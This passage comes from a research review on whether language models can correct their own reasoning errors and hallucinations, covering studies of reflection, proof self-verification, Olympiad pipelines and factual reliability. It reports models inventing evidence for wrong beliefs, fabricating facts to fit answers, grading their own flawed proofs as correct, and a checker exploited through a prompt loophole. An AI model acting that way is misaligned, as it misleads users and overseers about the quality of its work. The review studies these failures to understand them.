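Kang and colleagues then tested what a model learns from chains full of reflection. They took chains that reached the right answer repeatedly and cut them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two small models on each version, using 28 million tokens each time. Models trained on the longest version beat those trained on the shortest by 4.05 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better reflection for only 0.3.

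Those chains mostly repeated right answers, so they could hardly have taught much about correction. In another experiment, the team varied the share of chains containing a real correction from 0% to 100%. The trained models became no better at turning wrong answers into right ones. The team suggests that chains with a lot of reflection help because they show a model several ways to solve a problem, though it did not test this directly.

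Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In two models the team compared before and after this training, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, and the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3.

This method has a large gap because it does not count corrections made before the first candidate answer. Suppose a model working out Mina's coffee bill writes that April has 31 days, then "wait, 30", and then gives a total of $180. Kang and colleagues would record a correct first answer and no correction. Some of the improvement in first answers could therefore come from self-correction earlier in the chain.

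### Corrections before the first answer

In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined the first solution as well as later ones. In Qwen3-8B, reflection was 62.5% less frequent in the last solution than in the first. It also covered fewer of the necessary checks and traced errors less far towards their cause.

The researchers then inserted prompts telling the model that it had made an error early in the chain. The model truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases during the first solution, but in about 5% during later solutions. In those later solutions, it mostly made a superficial edit and continued with the faulty reasoning, or left the error alone.

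These results support the suspicion that Kang's count leaves out the part of the chain where reflection works best. The researchers told the model that there was an error, so the results do not show that models correct 67.1% of their early errors unaided. By the later solutions, the error was also further back in the text, which may have made it harder to undo.

Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that later solutions do harm. They report that up to 21.2% of cases went from right to wrong, but they left out every case in which both the first and later solutions were right, so the true share is lower. In their tests of seven models on five benchmarks, discarding later solutions changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points in either direction, so later solutions seem mostly useless here but not especially harmful.

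That seems to conflict with the 3.8 points Qwen3-8B lost when Kang's detector stopped it early, but the stopping rules differ. Jiang and colleagues stop a chain only once repeated short prompts keep producing the same answer, whereas Kang's detector stops it at the first candidate answer. Reflection may help until the answer stops changing and do little after that.

Further evidence on early corrections is mixed. Von Recum and colleagues changed one step in a model's chain of reasoning, for instance by adding a false mathematical fact, and let the model continue. The nine reasoning models they tested usually still reached the right answer, though less often when the change came early. Expressions of doubt seemed to help, since accuracy fell when the researchers paraphrased a chain in a way that removed them. However, the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved,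 and another model had written the false steps.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports much less encouraging results for models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Across more than a million chains of reasoning, the models changed strategy partway through in about 6.31%, and those chains tended to be less accurate. The count excludes small repairs such as redoing a multiplication, and the models were small. A prompt to reconsider did help when the model's word choices were most uncertain, raising accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 8.41 points.

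A model can also hold on to a wrong premise through long reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive visual puzzles. In 68% of the attempts examined, the model formed its wrong belief within the first two steps, and its later reasoning kept reinforcing it. Some models reasoned their way to the correct solution and then invented evidence for the wrong belief.

### Training a model to grade its own proofs

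Most of this training rewards a correct final answer, which a model can reach through faulty steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to judge whether a whole proof is sound. This is the strongest evidence that training can make self-correction work, and the most directly relevant to reasoning hallucinations.

Training began with a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete proof scores 1, a broadly sound one with small errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

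A verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing faults, which is itself a hallucination. The team therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. Adding its verdict to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate.

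Next came the generator, which writes proofs. Before special training it could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out faults, but it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors in them. Shao and colleagues had it write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (assessment score)

The assessment score depends on how closely the generator's grade matches the verifier's and on whether the faults the generator lists are real. If the format is correct and the listed faults are accurate, a sound proof that the generator grades honestly receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the generator grades it as worthless and 0 if it claims the proof is perfect. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, and the highest reward for fixing it.

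As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot. To produce new training data, the team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults. This process entirely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training.

The finished model can write a proof, assess it and revise it without outside help. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad, average proof quality rose substantially as the team allowed more attempts in sequence, up to eight. The team's own verifier graded these proofs, and the model had been trained to score well on that verifier, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

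The contest results are better evidence because human experts graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For each problem it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores do not separate the benefit of revision from that of having so many proofs to choose from. Still, the model did all the checking itself, without an answer key. When it could not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

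## Which errors models can correct unaided in 2025 and 2026

Shao and colleagues trained their model to grade its own proofs. General-purpose models can also correct some of their errors when asked, especially when the answer is easy to check, but they are much worse at correcting false facts.

### Answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models answer questions, then review and revise their own answers without outside help. One task was Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, in which the model has to make a list of conditions true all at once. Take two conditions, known as clauses:

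- A is true or B is true.
- A is false or B is false.

Setting both A and B to true satisfies the first clause but not the second. Setting A to true and B to false satisfies both. One problem in the study had 19 variables and 40 clauses. The variables can be set in 524,288 ways, but checking any one setting only requires reading the 40 short clauses.

Stav and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Checking an answer may take as much expertise as finding it. The correction and corruption rates below are calculated from the shares of answers that changed.

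| Model | SAT accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Last Exam accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
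| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models fixed at least half of their wrong answers and changed very few right answers to wrong ones. Mistral Large was the worst case, with these new errors making up 2.1% of the total. This fits the hypothesis that checking is easier than solving. A short program could do the same check perfectly, so the result is more useful as evidence about models than as a way to solve SAT.

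On Humanity's Last Exam, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, yet accuracy still rose. They started with so few right answers that correcting a small share of the wrong ones outweighed the losses. Some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second attempt could easily undo. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Those percentages match 17 and 15 out of 161 questions, a net gain of two.

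Stav and colleagues used no oracle labels, so their study avoids one of the faults that Jie Huang and colleagues found in earlier work. However, they did not compare review with self-consistency using the same number of model calls. Review took two calls per question on SAT and three on the exam, and a vote among two or three independent answers might have done as well on the exam.

The comparison was also fairer on Humanity's Last Exam, where both the first prompt and the review prompt included instructions to reason step by step. On SAT, the first prompt included an instruction to analyze the formula, but only the review prompt included one to check every clause. Including that instruction in the first prompt might have produced some of the gain.

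The problem is clearest on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of 23 mostly reasoning tasks, where the first prompt asked for just a short answer or a letter and the revision prompt allowed step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek V3.1's score on the open-ended questions rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, but much of that gain could come from being allowed to write out its reasoning. Gains also tended to be larger on tasks that two other language models had rated as needing more reasoning, a pattern that a first prompt with no room for reasoning would also produce. Scores rose by an average of 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations.

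### Correction compared with a plain chain of thought

CorrectBench, the benchmark in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compares correction methods against a basic prompt and a chain-of-thought prompt. Self-Refine scored higher than the chain-of-thought prompt on five of the six datasets where both have results. But the chain-of-thought prompt was a weak baseline, since it beat the basic prompt on only two of seven datasets and scored 12.6 points lower on programming.

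The largest gain also looks doubtful. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Self-Refine raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The starting score of 18.6% is below that, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the answer extraction.

A comparison on 150 mathematics problems from MATH is more useful because it also includes token counts. Chain-of-thought prompting reached 69.5% accuracy with an average of 1,804 tokens. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its draft, reached 75.0% with 2,019, solving about eight more problems with 12% more tokens. This is modest evidence that checking a draft can be a better use of tokens than writing a longer first answer, although the benchmark has no comparison with voting.

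The benchmark's finding that extra correction adds little to reasoning models is based mainly on DeepSeek-V3. The researchers class it as a reasoning model because its training data included output from DeepSeek-R1, but most people would call it a chat model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, improved considerably on most datasets, but it started from surprisingly low scores, including 19.9% on programming, so its gains may again reflect poor first answers. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish how much reasoning models gain from extra correction.

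### Olympiad proofs

Stronger evidence comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where an answer counts only with a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model check and revise its own proofs, with web search, code and all other tools turned off. (Yichen Huang is a different person from Jie Huang and Lei Huang.)

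1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it.
2. With a new prompt, the same model checks the proof step by step and lists errors and gaps without trying to fix them.
3. The model can then review the list and remove false alarms.
4. The model revises the proof, and the checking starts again.
5. The procedure accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and rejects it if serious faults persist.

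Huang and Yang repeated the whole procedure until it produced a correct solution. It solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. On the sixth, about covering a grid with rectangular tiles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's proof relied on the assumption that every tile lay entirely to one side of the uncovered squares. A tile can span both sides, so the rest of the proof failed.

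The baseline scores for the three models were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. These come from MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions and has human judges grade the proofs. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, likewise report that the best models scored slightly below 40% on this Olympiad. But the baselines are not single attempts. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose the one to submit. Other tests give a closer comparison with the model on its own:

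| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | With the pipeline | What the first score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Olympiad, 6 problems | 31.6% | 85.7% | Best of 32, chosen by the model |
| 2025 university competition (IMC) | 57.7% | 94.5% | The model alone |
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 basic problems | 55.2% | 69.5% | One call to the model |
| IMO-ProofBench, 30 advanced problems | 17.6% | 24.8% | One call to the model |

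The last two rows come from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), in which experts graded the proofs. The pipeline raised scores on every test, but by only 7.2 points on the advanced problems.

Extra computation explains some of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always ran out on the first attempt. Each later call gave it more tokens to continue, whether or not it had found an error. The full procedure can take thousands of calls per problem, far more than the 32 solutions in the baseline.

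Huang and Yang observed that their checker seldom missed critical errors, although they did not measure how often. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report that the pipeline's checker did much worse on the advanced problems. On 28 of the 30, the pipeline produced a proof that its checker gave full marks five times, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. They traced this to a loophole in the checking prompt, and also suspect that repeated revision makes a wrong proof look better to the checker without making it right.

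Their remedy is to take a doubtful claim out of the proof and give it to the model as a new problem. In separate calls that omit the original argument, the model tries to prove the claim and its opposite. If it proves the opposite, that is good reason to abandon the original approach. The remedy is consistent with Tsui's finding that models have a blind spot for errors in their own replies.

With this method, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the advanced problems rose from 23.8% to 85.7%, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 15.2% to 66.7%. An automatic grader with reference solutions marked the proofs, but the models never received its marks. The starting scores come from single calls, so the gains include the benefit of many more attempts. When both methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the new one more than doubled the earlier pipeline's expert-graded score at about a tenth of the cost, so higher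 spending doesn't explain its advantage.

These results are evidence for intrinsic self-correction because the same model did both the solving and the checking. Proofs that a model finds with Lean are evidence for external feedback. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language and accepts one only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 Olympiad, wrote its proofs in Lean. When Lean rejects a step, the model gets reliable information that it did not work out for itself. Even a model that could never spot its own mistakes could keep trying until Lean accepted a proof.

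### False and missing facts

Rereading can't supply an obscure fact that a model never learned, but more reasoning may help the model recall one that it did learn.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with versions that lacked the same reasoning training or had reasoning turned off. The models answered factual questions from memory on two benchmarks, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The results differed with the training recipe, as these examples show:

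| Reasoning training | Models compared | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example chains, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Example chains, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
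| Example chains only | Llama-3.1-8B → DeepSeek's reasoning version | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Example chains only | Llama-3.3-70B → DeepSeek's reasoning version | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained with both reinforcement learning and example chains improved on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse on TriviaQA, and the five trained only on example chains had lower average scores across the two benchmarks. Even DeepSeek-R1 failed on more than 70% of SimpleQA questions.

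Yao and colleagues also used another language model to look for chains of thought that kept returning to the same flawed idea in different words. It flagged 5.6% of the wrong SimpleQA answers from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training, and 17.8% of those from DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning. When asked for a line from a television series, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented quotation until it reached its length limit, and never gave an answer.

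*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on the technical documents that define internet protocols, which gave the researchers a definite record to check each claim against. In one test, they put about three false claims into each question. The model gave consistently false answers to 484 of the 863 questions and reliably rejected the errors in only 92.

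In the chains that led to false answers, the model corrected 28.9% of the planted claims, rejected 45.1% and adopted 25.9%. It also introduced an average of 5.25 false claims of its own per chain and adopted 56.0% of those. In some cases it identified the planted error, then invented supporting facts so that its answer would still fit the question.

A second group of questions contained no planted errors, but the model answered them incorrectly. It reflected an average of 9.33 times per chain on these, compared with 4.40 on questions it answered correctly. Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection reinforces false claims. But harder questions could cause both more reflection and more errors, so the comparison does not show that reflection caused the errors.

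The researchers then edited chains of reasoning to see whether a correction would change the final answer. The model accepted 71.8% of the edits, but only 22.5% of cases changed from a false outcome to a correct one. Earlier edits had more effect than later ones. A model can therefore accept a correction and still reach the wrong answer, because other false claims remain or it generates new ones.

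### Whether better reasoning makes facts less reliable

Some of these results suggest that training a model to reason better makes it less reliable on facts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed the evidence for this trade-off. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability after some intervention and ΔF the change in factual reliability. A trade-off would mean:

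ΔR > δR and ΔF < −δF

Here δR and δF are the smallest changes the researchers would count as meaningful, and they are fixed before the test. Both changes must come from the same intervention, with other conditions matched. Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources and found none that established such a case.

The trade-off may still exist, because most of the studies could not have settled the question. Yao and colleagues compared already released models, which differed in training data, rewards and other choices as well as in recipe. Lu and colleagues measured false claims but not reasoning ability. In a better test, researchers would train two copies of one model, changing a single part of the training for one copy, and give both the same reasoning and factual questions. There is good evidence that some reasoning models are worse on facts, but not yet that better reasoning is the cause.

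### Correcting an answer or withholding it

A model that can't correct a false claim can still avoid making it by declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it corrects 10 of its 40 wrong answers, it has 70 right and 30 wrong. If it withholds those 10 instead, it has 60 right and 30 wrong. Both approaches remove 10 hallucinations, but only correction raises accuracy. Withholding can also remove right answers, which makes the model less useful.

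Accuracy counts a false answer and a missing answer alike, so some of the drop that Yao and colleagues measured may reflect unfinished answers rather than false ones. Yu and colleagues warn that the hallucination rates companies publish come from different tests and scoring methods, so they cannot be combined into a single ranking.

To withhold its wrong answers, a model needs some signal that it may be wrong. Yao and colleagues asked models each question 10 times and treated the share of matching answers as confidence. They measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where zero is ideal. After reasoning training, the gap fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, but rose from about 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which was trained only on example reasoning chains. Qwen3-14B's confidence is therefore a poorer guide to when it should withhold an answer.

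Lu and colleagues tested seven ways to detect hallucinations in long chains of reasoning. The best, semantic entropy, samples many answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It classified 79% of cases correctly but took up to two hours for one input of about 1,000 tokens. Methods of this kind also tend to miss false claims that a model repeats confidently every time. Finding those errors requires an outside source.
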